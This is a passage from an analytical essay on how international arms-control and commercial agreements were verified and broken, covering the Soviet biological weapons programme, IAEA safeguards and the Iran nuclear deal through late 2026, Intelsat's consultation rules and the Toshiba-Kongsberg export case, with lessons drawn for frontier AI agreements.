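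Some Western scientists thought the Soviet explanation could be true. One of them was Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to renounce biological weapons. In 1992 and 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed, he took a team to the city to investigate. The authorities had confiscated hospital records, so the team used an official list of the dead, gravestones and interviews with families to work out where each victim had been in early April 1979. Two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples and notes, which showed that the victims had breathed in the bacteria.

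Meselson and his colleagues published the results in *Science* in 1994. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory to the edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died in villages farther along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, shortly before people fell ill. Bad meat would have made people ill wherever it was sold, rather than along the path of the wind. The researchers concluded that the laboratory had released the bacteria into the air. They could not tell from the map alone why the laboratory had so much of the material.

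Other governments learned the scale of the programme from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. His account led Margaret Thatcher and President George H. W. Bush to privately press the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, about the programme. Alibekov left for the United States in 1992 and became known as Ken Alibek.

### The admission and the visits

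Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. He acknowledged the programme in early 1992 and ordered an end to it in April. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites his acknowledgement as an example of a party to the convention admitting a breach. Russia's declaration to the other members that year dated the offensive work from 1946 to March 1992, so it had continued for seventeen years after the convention took effect.

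The two sides had already exchanged visits in 1991. In January, British and American experts toured four Biopreparat sites. They left convinced that they had seen an offensive programme, because the equipment went well beyond what vaccine work seemed to need, but their hosts denied it and withheld some of the access they wanted. In December, a Soviet team toured American sites. Alibek, who was on the team, wrote that he came home persuaded that the American programme had ended, but his superiors wanted a report that said the opposite.

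In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits. Each side could visit the other's non-military biological sites at any time, and visits to military sites would follow once they agreed on rules. British and American teams went to Russian sites in 1993 and 1994. The Russians then visited sites in Britain and the United States, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer, and treated what they found as suspicious.

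The three governments never agreed on the rules for military sites. Russia wanted equal access to military installations in other countries, and its armed forces were reluctant to open their laboratories. The visits stopped in 1994, and the talks faded soon afterwards. Outsiders have still not inspected Russia's main military biological laboratories. Finke notes that the United States still accuses Russia of violating the convention and that Russia accuses the United States of the same.

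The demand for equal access was fair in principle, but it was also useful to the side with more to hide. American drug companies learned that foreign inspectors might visit their factories and publicly cast doubt on them, and they remembered this when negotiators began to discuss inspections for all parties.

### The protocol of 2001

Members of the convention began negotiating an inspection protocol in 1995. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a complete draft of about 200 pages. Under the draft, governments would declare their biodefence programmes and certain other facilities. A new organisation would send staff to randomly chosen declared sites and could investigate a suspicious site or outbreak when a member asked.

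On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other negotiators that the United States would not accept the draft protocol and that further changes would not help. He argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat, who would leave an illegal laboratory off the list of declared sites. He also argued that visiting inspectors could learn secrets about American defences against biological attack and about American companies' products. Finally, he thought the protocol would weaken the export controls that Western countries used to keep sensitive equipment from suspected states.

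His first argument had some force, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose there are 1,000 honest laboratories and 5 weapons laboratories, and inspectors find 80 per cent of the weapons laboratories and 5 per cent of the honest ones suspicious. Visiting them all would produce 4 correct accusations and 50 false ones, so about 93 per cent of the accusations would be wrong. Governments could miss a real programme among the false alarms, and might soon stop taking the findings seriously. Inspectors in Antarctica have an easier job because there are only a few dozen stations and a missile battery is easy to distinguish from a weather station.

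Supporters of the protocol replied that its random visits were meant to check declarations, not to catch cheats on their own. A government with a secret programme would have to maintain a false account for years in front of specialists, and risk an investigation if they found inconsistencies. Hosts could cover equipment and limit access to protect secrets. The chemical industry had accepted stricter inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and remained in business. American negotiators had also spent years asking for fewer and weaker visits, which made it awkward for them to complain afterwards that the visits were too weak.

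The argument about biodefence was harder to answer. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed several secret American projects that studied biological threats by reproducing parts of them. Officials said the work was defensive and legal, while some arms control specialists thought it came close to breaching the convention. Both sides could use the story, because Washington had good reason to conceal such work from possible attackers, but Americans would have been alarmed to find it in Russia.

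The protocol would probably have made cheating harder, as its supporters argued, but the Americans were right that cheating would still not have been very hard. The weakest part of the American position was that it offered little in the protocol's place. In December 2001 the United States tried to end the negotiators' mandate, and the members adjourned their conference for a year.

### The verification talks in 2026

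Members did not seriously return to verification for two decades. In 2021 the United States proposed an expert group on strengthening the convention, according to the newsletter CBW Events. In 2022 all members agreed to set up a working group, which must decide by consensus.

In the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the chairman proposed a second working group to deal only with compliance and verification. It would consider compulsory declarations, on-site and off-site checks, and ways to investigate an alleged breach quickly while protecting military and commercial secrets. The draft would also increase the convention's permanent staff from four people to seven.

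The BWC Working Group met in Geneva from 17 to 21 August 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the draft has broad support but that Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. The American delegation questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. Eleven months earlier, President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using an AI system for verification.

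On the last day, the Dutch delegate offered a compromise on what the second group would discuss. Its topics would follow the convention's list of prohibitions: forbidden activities, then agents and their quantities, then equipment and means of delivery. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said the text was meant to avoid prescribing too much to the experts. The other delegates, chaired by Frederico Meyer of Brazil, accepted the compromise.

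By the end of August the members had provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft, but any of them can reopen the agreed parts if the rest fails. They have five working days left, from 7 to 11 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding" (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). Even a deal would be a modest success, because under the October 2025 draft the second group would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032. Meyer has been looking for ways to put some decisions into effect at the 2027 conference instead.

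### How much did inspection matter?

The two treaties differ in several ways at once:

| | Antarctica | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **Gain from a breach** | An expensive remote base with no legal title | A weapon that others may not know about |
| **Visibility** | Ships, airstrips and buildings on open ice | Work indoors that can pass for medicine |
| **Places to check** | A few dozen stations | Thousands of laboratories and factories |
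| **Inspection** | At any time, without the host's consent | None |
| **Record** | No known military base | A huge Soviet breach |

The Antarctic pledge would probably have held with far less inspection than it had. Inspectors did not visit some stations for decades, and there is no sign that anyone fortified one. That is weak evidence, because nobody was checking those stations, but a base of any military value would need regular supplies and satellites would probably see it. The claimants also had a strong interest in keeping the treaty, because without it they would again have to defend their claims against each other and the great powers.

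Inspection did help to get the Antarctic Treaty signed. The United States would have been reluctant to leave Soviet stations in Antarctica unwatched, and Australia had the same worry about Soviet stations in the sector it claimed. The right to inspect reassured both countries even in years when they did not use it. The Soviet Union could agree because an inspector in Antarctica would learn almost nothing about the country itself, whereas an inspector at a laboratory near Moscow might learn a great deal. Because of this trade-off between transparency and security, states tend to accept inspection where they have least to hide. A simple comparison of inspected and uninspected pledges will therefore make inspection look more effective than it is.

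The biological pledge also held better than the Soviet case suggests. The convention has 189 parties, and governments have credibly accused only a few of them of keeping weapons. CBW Events points out that the weapons never became as widespread as many commentators had feared, and gives the convention a major part of the credit. Most parties never wanted such weapons, so keeping the pledge took little restraint. The convention failed to stop the Soviet Union, which wanted them and had the scientists, money and secrecy to build them.

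Adding inspection to the convention in 1972 might have kept the Soviet Union out. Even if the Soviet Union had accepted inspection, routine visits might still have missed its programme. After its defeat in 1991, Iraq had to admit UN inspectors with far stronger powers than any treaty would have given them, yet it denied having had an offensive biological programme until July 1995. The inspectors took four years to force that admission, largely by tracing imports that Iraq could not explain, and Iraq is much smaller than the Soviet Union was.

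A prompt investigation at Sverdlovsk might have done better than routine inspections of laboratories. Meselson's team reconstructed the outbreak from graves and interviews thirteen years later. A team that arrived within weeks and had access to the hospitals could have learned how the victims were infected and where they had been. Because this kind of inspection responds to an event, inspectors don't have to find the few laboratories violating the convention among the many that comply, but they also would not detect a programme that had no accidents.

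Verification also depends on what governments do with the findings. After Pasechnik's defection in 1989, Britain and the United States had a senior insider's account of the Soviet biological weapons programme. They raised it with Moscow only in private, partly because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev while he was ending the Cold War. Moscow closed some facilities and hid others, and by Russia's own dates the offensive work continued for more than two years after the two governments knew about it.

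## Nuclear safeguards and Iran's breakout time

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, had a permanent body of inspectors. They work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna and plan their visits around the time a government would need to turn its nuclear material into a bomb. In 2015 Iran and six powers reached a stricter agreement based on the same principle. Inspectors found that Iran complied with it until the United States withdrew in 2018.

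### The bargain

Under the NPT, the five states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons for the time being. They promise to negotiate towards disarmament and not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons. All other members promise never to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards. In return they may develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

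Most members would probably rather do without nuclear weapons as long as their neighbours do too, so for them the treaty is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma. Inspections reassure them that their neighbours are complying. The right to nuclear energy complicates this, because a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. A member can come close to building a weapon without breaking any rule, so the others need to find out quickly if it goes further.

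### How often inspectors need to look

The IAEA measures material in "significant quantities". The IAEA glossary of 2022 defines one as the approximate amount from which the manufacture of a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded, allowing for losses along the way. The agency also estimates a conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency's 2001 glossary ties its detection goals to these times:

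| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium** | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in other forms | 1 month |
| **The same materials in used reactor fuel** | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| **Low-enriched or natural uranium** | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

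According to the IAEA's 2001 glossary, detection time should roughly equal conversion time, which is the time a state needs to turn nuclear material into bomb parts. This rule leaves other governments almost no time to respond. With weapon-grade metal, a state could have its bomb parts ready two or three weeks before the detection goal expired. The agency pessimistically assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else the bomb needs, and it leaves out the time for transport and final assembly. Even so, the goals do more to deter than to prevent, because a government that diverts material must expect the world to find out at about the time it finishes its first bomb.

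Inspectors rely mainly on accounting. A plant's operator records all the nuclear material that enters and leaves, and regularly measures what is on hand. The opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments, should equal the closing stock. Inspectors check the books, take their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to tell whether anyone has touched the material between visits.

Inspectors need the cameras as well as measurements because measurement errors at a large plant can hide a theft. Suppose a plant handles 2,000 kg of plutonium a year and its annual balance has a standard error of 10 kg. To limit false alarms to 5 per cent of years without a theft, inspectors must disregard any shortfall below about 16 kg. Removing 8 kg, one significant quantity, would then set off the alarm only 20 per cent of the time. To raise that to 90 per cent, the standard error would have to fall below 3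 kg. The 2001 glossary calls a detection probability of 20 per cent "low" and one of 90 per cent "high".

### What accounting missed in Iraq

Accounting can show whether a state has diverted material it declared, but not whether it has material it never declared. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret enrichment programme, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Iraq had also begun a crash effort in 1990 to make a bomb from the reactor fuel that the inspectors had been checking.

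Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) find that the most significant changes in the safeguards system came after 1991. In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2 to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. It already had the power to take some of the measures, such as swabbing for traces of uranium at places inspectors already visited. The rest required new consent, which states give by signing an Additional Protocol, drawn up in 1997. They must then declare much more, including uranium mines and factories that make centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can also visit places outside the declared plants, usually at a day's notice.

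The protocol is voluntary, but the IAEA can offer states an incentive to adopt it. The agency can conclude that all the nuclear material in a country is in peaceful use only if the country has the protocol in force. Once it reaches that conclusion, it may inspect some plants less often.

### Leaving at three months' notice

Article X of the NPT, like the Limited Test Ban Treaty, lets a member withdraw at three months' notice to protect its supreme interests. The member must also explain the "extraordinary events" behind its decision to the other members and to the UN Security Council. Each state judges for itself whether the events are serious enough. Three months is short compared with other treaties; Finke cites a survey of 86 international agreements in which most notice periods were longer than four months.

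North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, and in February 1993 the IAEA asked to see two sites where North Korea might have hidden the waste. North Korea responded in March by giving notice of withdrawal. It suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two reactors.

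That agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. In December North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT and that it needed to give only one more day's notice, because it had used up the rest in 1993. It tested a bomb in October 2006. The United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, according to Finke, but this has not restored inspections. In November 2026 the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô reported Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, as saying that North Korea had been extending an enrichment plant at Yongbyon since mid-September.

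Other governments knew within hours that the inspectors had left North Korea, which first tested a nuclear weapon nearly four years later. That gave them plenty of time under the timing rule, but they could not agree on a response. China opposed pressure in the Security Council, the United States was preparing to invade Iraq, and North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. North Korea had also acquired its reactor fuel and expertise while a member of the NPT, and Article X did not require it to return anything when it withdrew.

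### The Iran agreement of 2015

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA's governing board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts that the Council told Iran to stop certain nuclear activities and imposed a series of sanctions when Iran did not. By 2013 American officials estimated that Iran could make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb in two or three months.

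In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, known as the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. The other parties would lift their nuclear sanctions, and Iran would accept limits meant to extend its breakout time to about a year:

| | Before | Under the agreement | Limit lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Centrifuges installed** | About 19,000 | About 6,100, with 5,060 enriching | 10 years |
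| **Enrichment level** | Up to nearly 20% | 3.67% | 15 years |
| **Enriched uranium in stock** | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| **Underground plant at Fordow** | Enriching | No enrichment | 15 years |

Iran also removed the core of its reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium.

A rough calculation shows why negotiators limited both Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. Enrichment effort is measured in separative work units. Making one significant quantity of 90 per cent uranium takes about 4,700 units from natural uranium but only about 1,500 from uranium already at 3.67 per cent, because most of the effort goes into the early stages. Iran's basic centrifuge does about 0.9 units a year. Before the agreement, Iran had about 10,200 of them running, which could do about 9,200 units a year. With its large enriched stock, it needed about two months to make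 one significant quantity. With 5,060 centrifuges, it could do about 4,550 units a year. The permitted 300 kg of enriched uranium would supply only a quarter of the feed, so Iran would need about 3,900 units, or ten months of work, plus the time to rearrange its equipment.

Inspectors could enter Natanz daily, and electronic instruments measured the enrichment level there continuously. Iran applied the Additional Protocol provisionally. Inspectors were also to monitor the production of centrifuge parts for 20 years and track uranium from the mines for 25 years, so a secret plant would have needed secret supplies of both centrifuge parts and uranium.

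The negotiators set deadlines for disputes over suspicious sites. If the IAEA asked to visit one, it and Iran had 14 days to agree on terms. If they failed, a commission of the parties had 7 days to decide, by five votes out of eight, and Iran then had 3 days to comply. Critics objected that 24 days was long enough to remove evidence. American officials replied that traces of uranium would still be detectable. That is true of work with nuclear material, but Iran could have removed computers or explosives-testing equipment without leaving such traces.

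A party that believed Iran was in serious breach could also start a 35-day dispute procedure and then notify the Security Council. The old UN sanctions would return after another 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. The 2015 negotiators kept the veto, which Baruch had wanted to abolish in 1946, but arranged the vote so that a veto would restore sanctions rather than block them.

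With a breakout time of 12 months, the inspection and sanctions process fits within the timing rule. In the slowest case, inspectors enter a suspicious site 24 days after asking and the sanctions return 65 days later, for a total of 89 days. That leaves about nine months for the sanctions to take effect or for governments to prepare something stronger. With the old breakout time of two or three months, Iran could have produced enough material for a weapon before the sanctions returned. The weak point is that the 24 days begin only once inspectors know which site to ask about.

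### What the inspectors found, and who left

The agreement took effect in January 2016. In its quarterly reports over the next two years, the IAEA found Iran within the limits on uranium enrichment, stockpiles and centrifuges. Iran twice slightly exceeded a cap on heavy water, which some reactors use, and sent the excess abroad. The Trump administration itself certified Iran's compliance to Congress twice in 2017.

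President Trump took the United States out of the agreement on 8 May 2018. The next day the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, said that Iran was implementing its nuclear commitments. The United States had restored all its sanctions by November, so the political bargain failed even though the verification had worked.

The United States, which was not under inspection, was the first party to leave the agreement. Trump announced the withdrawal on television, so detecting the breach required no inspectors, but Iran and the other parties had no effective response to it. The mechanism for restoring sanctions applied only to Iran. European governments tried to keep trade going, but their companies gave up business in Iran rather than lose access to American banks and customers. Iran's only remedy was a clause that let it stop meeting its own commitments if sanctions returned.

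The Iranians could have foreseen some of this. The agreement was a political commitment that the Senate had never approved as a treaty, and in March 2015 forty-seven Republican senators had warned Iran in an open letter that the next president could revoke it. President Obama probably could not have won the two-thirds vote a treaty needs, so the only American promise available was one that might not outlast his presidency. Truman had faced much the same difficulty with Roosevelt's atomic promises to Britain.

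### The critics' case

Critics of the agreement thought the United States was right to leave, or at least that it had made a bad bargain. Their strongest argument was the expiry dates. The limits on centrifuges would begin to lapse in January 2026 and those on stocks and enrichment in January 2031. Obama acknowledged in 2015 that Iran's breakout time could shrink almost to zero by the agreement's last years. Iran could thus have kept every promise, received sanctions relief, and ended up closer to a bomb than when it started. On this view, the United States resembled Fearon's declining state.

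The critics also objected to what the agreement left out. It did not restrict Iran's missiles, and a separate UN resolution only called on Iran not to work on those designed to carry nuclear weapons. The agreement also did not restrict Iran's support for armed groups such as Hezbollah in Lebanon, which would benefit if sanctions relief gave Iran more money. Early in 2018 Israeli agents stole a large archive from Tehran containing details of Iran's nuclear weapons work before 2004. The critics believed the archive showed that Iran had lied about that work and kept the knowledge for later use.

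Defenders replied that some duties had no expiry date. Iran would still belong to the NPT, it had promised to seek ratification of the Additional Protocol, and the parties had until 2031 to negotiate new limits. They also thought that insisting on settling every issue together would have produced no agreement at all. Later talks give this view some support. In February 2026, according to KIOS's *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks wrap up with no announcement of a deal* (2026), the United States wanted Iran to end enrichment and to roll back its missile programme and its support for armed groups. Iran refused to discuss the missiles or the groups, even after one war and with an American fleet gathering nearby.

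The defenders have the stronger argument about dates. The critics feared that Iran would be free of the stock limit in 2031, but it exceeded that limit in July 2019, after the American withdrawal. But Iran's conduct since then has strengthened the critics' suspicions. The Jewish Press editorial *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) argues that Iran amassed highly enriched uranium far beyond any plausible civilian need instead of simply waiting for diplomacy. Iran could have protested against the sanctions without enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

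### From a year to a week

Iran stayed within the limits for more than a year after the American withdrawal. In July 2019 it exceeded the cap on its enriched uranium stock and then began enriching beyond 3.67 per cent. It reached 20 per cent in January 2021 and 60 per cent that April. It also cut back inspection. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and removed many of the IAEA's cameras in June 2022.

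These steps nearly eliminated the breakout time. Enriching from 60 to 90 per cent takes only about 60 separative work units for one significant quantity, so even the 5,060 basic centrifuges allowed in 2015 could have done it in less than a week. By then Iran had many more centrifuges, including better ones. Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants often and would probably have noticed a breakout within days, but that would have left too little time for any diplomatic response to take effect. Only governments with forces ready to strike could have acted in time. Iran said throughout that it did not want a bomb, and as far as the inspectors knew, it had not enriched to weapon grade.

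A separate dispute concerned uranium traces that inspectors had found at several undeclared sites, mostly from work done many years earlier. The IAEA's wider powers had helped it find the traces, but it could not make Iran explain them. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations. Iran responded the same day by declaring a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that inspectors were due to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day.

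### The strikes and the return of sanctions

The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the Israeli attacks lasted until 24 June. According to a later IAEA report, published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, the agency stopped its inspections when the Israeli attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of June for their safety. The report says that Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency on 2 July, and that Grossi objected that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

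Britain, France and Germany started the process of restoring UN sanctions on 28 August. The United States had tried to restore them in 2020, but thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members refused to recognise the attempt because the United States had already left the agreement. This time, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia and China deny that the return was lawful.

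The mechanism had worked as intended, but too late to affect Iran's decisions about enrichment. It may also have reduced inspectors' access. On 9 September, Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran did not carry them out after the sanctions returned, and it formally ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution against Iran.

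American and Iranian negotiators met again in Geneva on 26 February 2026 and planned technical talks for the following week. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Israel's attack in June 2025 had also come during a series of talks. Neither side had promised a standstill, but after two such attacks Iran has reason to doubt that negotiating protects it.

The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) describes the memorandum that Presidents Donald Trump and Masoud Pezeshkian signed on 17 June to end the war. Iran repeated its promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the United States promised to end all its sanctions. The two governments agreed that, at a minimum, Iran's enriched uranium would be diluted in the country under IAEA supervision. They set an extendable 60-day deadline for negotiating the details.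 The ceasefire broke down two weeks after it was announced, when the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated.

### Late 2026

Before the first strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. About 42 kg of this material contains a significant quantity of uranium-235, so the stock would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Nobody outside Iran knows how much has survived. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* says the agency believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site. The IAEA aims to detect any diversion of this kind of material within one month, but by November 2026 its inspectors had been unable to check the stock for about seventeen months.

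On 9 September the IAEA board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto any new measure there. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The 2015 agreement included a procedure that bypassed the veto, but the Europeans have already used it.

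In its report of 13 November, the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News. That is not evidence of a diversion. The Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported that in October Grossi had seen no sign that Iran was repairing or rebuilding its damaged plants. But inspectors have had access only to the Bushehr power station, and they still do not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is.

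Iran says it will not let inspectors into the bombed sites until the war ends permanently and the United States meets Iran's conditions. The Times of Israel reported that Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks. Iran's mission in Vienna also claimed that an attacker could use the inspectors' information to choose targets. The Jewish Press argues that the NPT does not make inspections conditional on political statements, and that transparency is the surest protection against attack.

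The editorial is right about the treaty, but recent events do not support its claim about protection. Natanz and Fordow were under regular inspection when Israel and the United States bombed them. The inspectors did not necessarily help the attackers, since both countries had their own intelligence and had known about the two plants for years. Even so, Iran's fear resembles the one Coe and Vaynman attribute to Iraq in the 1990s. Grossi has proposed that inspectors return in small technical steps, which would let Iran reveal less at a time.

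## Commercial restraint in Intelsat and the export-control groups

Governments can make it harder for another country to build a bomb by refusing to sell it the machinery. A refusal achieves little if the buyer gets the same machine elsewhere, so exporting countries have promised not to quietly make sales that their partners have refused. Members of Intelsat, an international satellite consortium, practised commercial restraint to protect a network they owned together. They agreed to consult before setting up systems that might take its customers.

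### The duty to consult

In 1961, President Kennedy offered the world American leadership in satellite communications. Rein and Frank's *The Legal Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System* describes the interim agreement that followed in 1964 and the permanent one in 1971. Intelsat charged much the same for a circuit on any route, so revenue from the busy North Atlantic route helped pay for links to poorer countries.

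A rival could upset this arrangement by serving only the busy routes. Suppose Intelsat's network costs 100 a year and carries 100 units of traffic, half of it across the Atlantic, so it charges 1 per unit everywhere. A private company charges 0.8 on the Atlantic and takes 25 units. Intelsat then has to charge 1.33 per unit to cover the same costs, which drives away more Atlantic customers and raises prices for the poorer countries.

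Article XIV(d) of the 1971 Intelsat agreement, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series, required a member planning a separate system for international public telecommunications to consult the Assembly of Parties, made up of all member governments, before setting it up or using it. The Assembly had six months to reply on whether the system was technically compatible with Intelsat's, whether it would cause "significant economic harm", and whether it would prejudice direct links among all the participants. Domestic systems had to pass only the technical test, and purely military ones were exempt.

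The Assembly gave its findings "in the form of recommendations". If a member refused to consult, the Assembly could treat it as having left Intelsat. But a member that consulted, received an unfavourable finding and went ahead anyway had arguably done all that Article XIV(d) required. Critics could have cited another clause, which required members to further the agreement's principles, including the aim of a single global system. It is unclear whether arbitrators would have accepted that argument.

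The wording was a compromise. European governments wanted their own satellites and would not let Intelsat forbid them, while the United States wanted a single network, for which American companies would build most of the satellites. The members agreed to a standstill of at most six months. Because a satellite takes years to plan and build, the Assembly had plenty of time to respond under the timing rule, but it could only give an opinion.

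From 1972 the United States, then the only Western country able to launch large communications satellites, made launches for separate international systems depend largely on Intelsat's findings. This gave the findings more weight, but the United States lost that leverage after Europe's Ariane rocket first flew in 1979.

Regional systems in Europe, the Arab countries and South-East Asia went through consultations in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The Assembly does not seem to have rejected any of them. Each was likely to take only a little of Intelsat's traffic, but five systems that each took 4 per cent would together take a fifth.

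### The American decision of 1984

In 1983 American companies began applying to run private satellites across the Atlantic. In November 1984 President Reagan determined that such systems were "required in the national interest", and the United States, which had pressed for a single network, began licensing competitors to it.

The administration tried to limit the harm to Intelsat. According to an American text reproduced by JAXA, the Japanese space agency, private systems could offer capacity only by sale or long-term lease. They could not connect it to the public telephone network, except in emergencies. This protected Intelsat's main source of revenue. The government admitted that no such rule could be "air-tight", but it expected foreign telephone authorities to police the services in their own countries. Most of those authorities were state monopolies with a stake in Intelsat, so they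 had a financial reason to report violations.

PanAmSat, the first of the private companies to operate, completed its consultation with Intelsat and launched a satellite on an Ariane rocket in June 1988. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened six months later. Article XIV covered only satellites, so the members had made no promise about fibre-optic cables, which became Intelsat's strongest competitor for telephone calls. The United States lifted the restriction on telephone traffic in stages during the 1990s.

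Intelsat's members turned it into a private company in 2001, and it bought PanAmSat five years later. A small treaty organisation, ITSO, remained to make sure the company kept serving poor and remote countries. The company was supposed to fund ITSO at a level the two would negotiate in good faith. In *DG Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2025), ITSO complains that Intelsat refused to use the agreed formula and paid a much lower amount that it chose itself. ITSO is a party to this dispute, but it is clearly in a weak position because it depends on the company it supervises for money. Intelsat went through bankruptcy from 2020 to 2022, and the Luxembourg company SES bought it in 2025.

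The United States kept its promise to consult, so this was not a breach in the narrow sense. Breaking up the monopoly also probably did little harm, since Intelsat continued to grow for years after 1984 and many customers paid less. But the other members had no way to hold the United States to the policy that had persuaded them to join.

### Intelsat as a model for AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", founded by the United States and eight allies. AGI here means AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would agree to ban all training of the most advanced models outside the project, a much stronger promise than Intelsat's duty to consult.

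The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other founders would have 15 per cent between them, so all nine founders together could just reach two-thirds of the votes. Half the data centres would be on American soil, but leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut them down. The project would also encrypt each model and divide it among the founders, if that were technically possible.

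Forethought intends these measures to guard against an American takeover of the project. They address a weakness that Intelsat never fixed, but would not fully remove it. If American engineers disabled the switches, the United States would still have half the computers and probably most of the expertise, and could train another model. The proposal is tentative, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong.

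### Toshiba and Kongsberg

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used COCOM, a committee in Paris, to agree on what not to sell to communist countries. The Los Angeles Times article *Allies to Tighten Export Controls* explains that COCOM decided by consensus and had no regulatory apparatus. Each government had to enforce the rules on its own companies.

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half owned by Toshiba, contracted to sell the Soviet Union four machines for cutting ship propellers. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) puts the price at $17.4 million. Each machine could move its cutting tools along nine axes at once, so it could shape the smooth propellers that make a submarine quiet. COCOM banned the sale of machines with more than two axes. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was selling a simpler, two-axis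 model to a civilian plant in Leningrad. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computer controls and also described them falsely. Toshiba Machine sold four five-axis machines in 1983 for another $10.7 million.

Accounts differ on how the sales came to light. In one, an employee of Wako Koeki, the Japanese trading company that had introduced the Soviet buyer, tried to blackmail his colleagues and then wrote to COCOM. In the other, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and looked for the reason. Both may be true. TIMEWELL, a Japanese business website, dates the letter to December 1985, and the first American intelligence on the sales came in early or mid-1986.

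*The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA analyst's personal account, suggests that Japan did not want to know about Toshiba's export-control violation. Japan denied the first American allegations in 1986. That December Fred Iklé, an American under secretary of defense, presented better intelligence, but Japan rejected it, using information from Toshiba. Iklé had asked in 1961 what governments would do after detecting a violation. Norway began a serious investigation early in 1987, but Japan opened one only after the American press had reported the story and Congress had taken an interest. Japan admitted the violation that summer, by which time all the machines had been working for more than two years.

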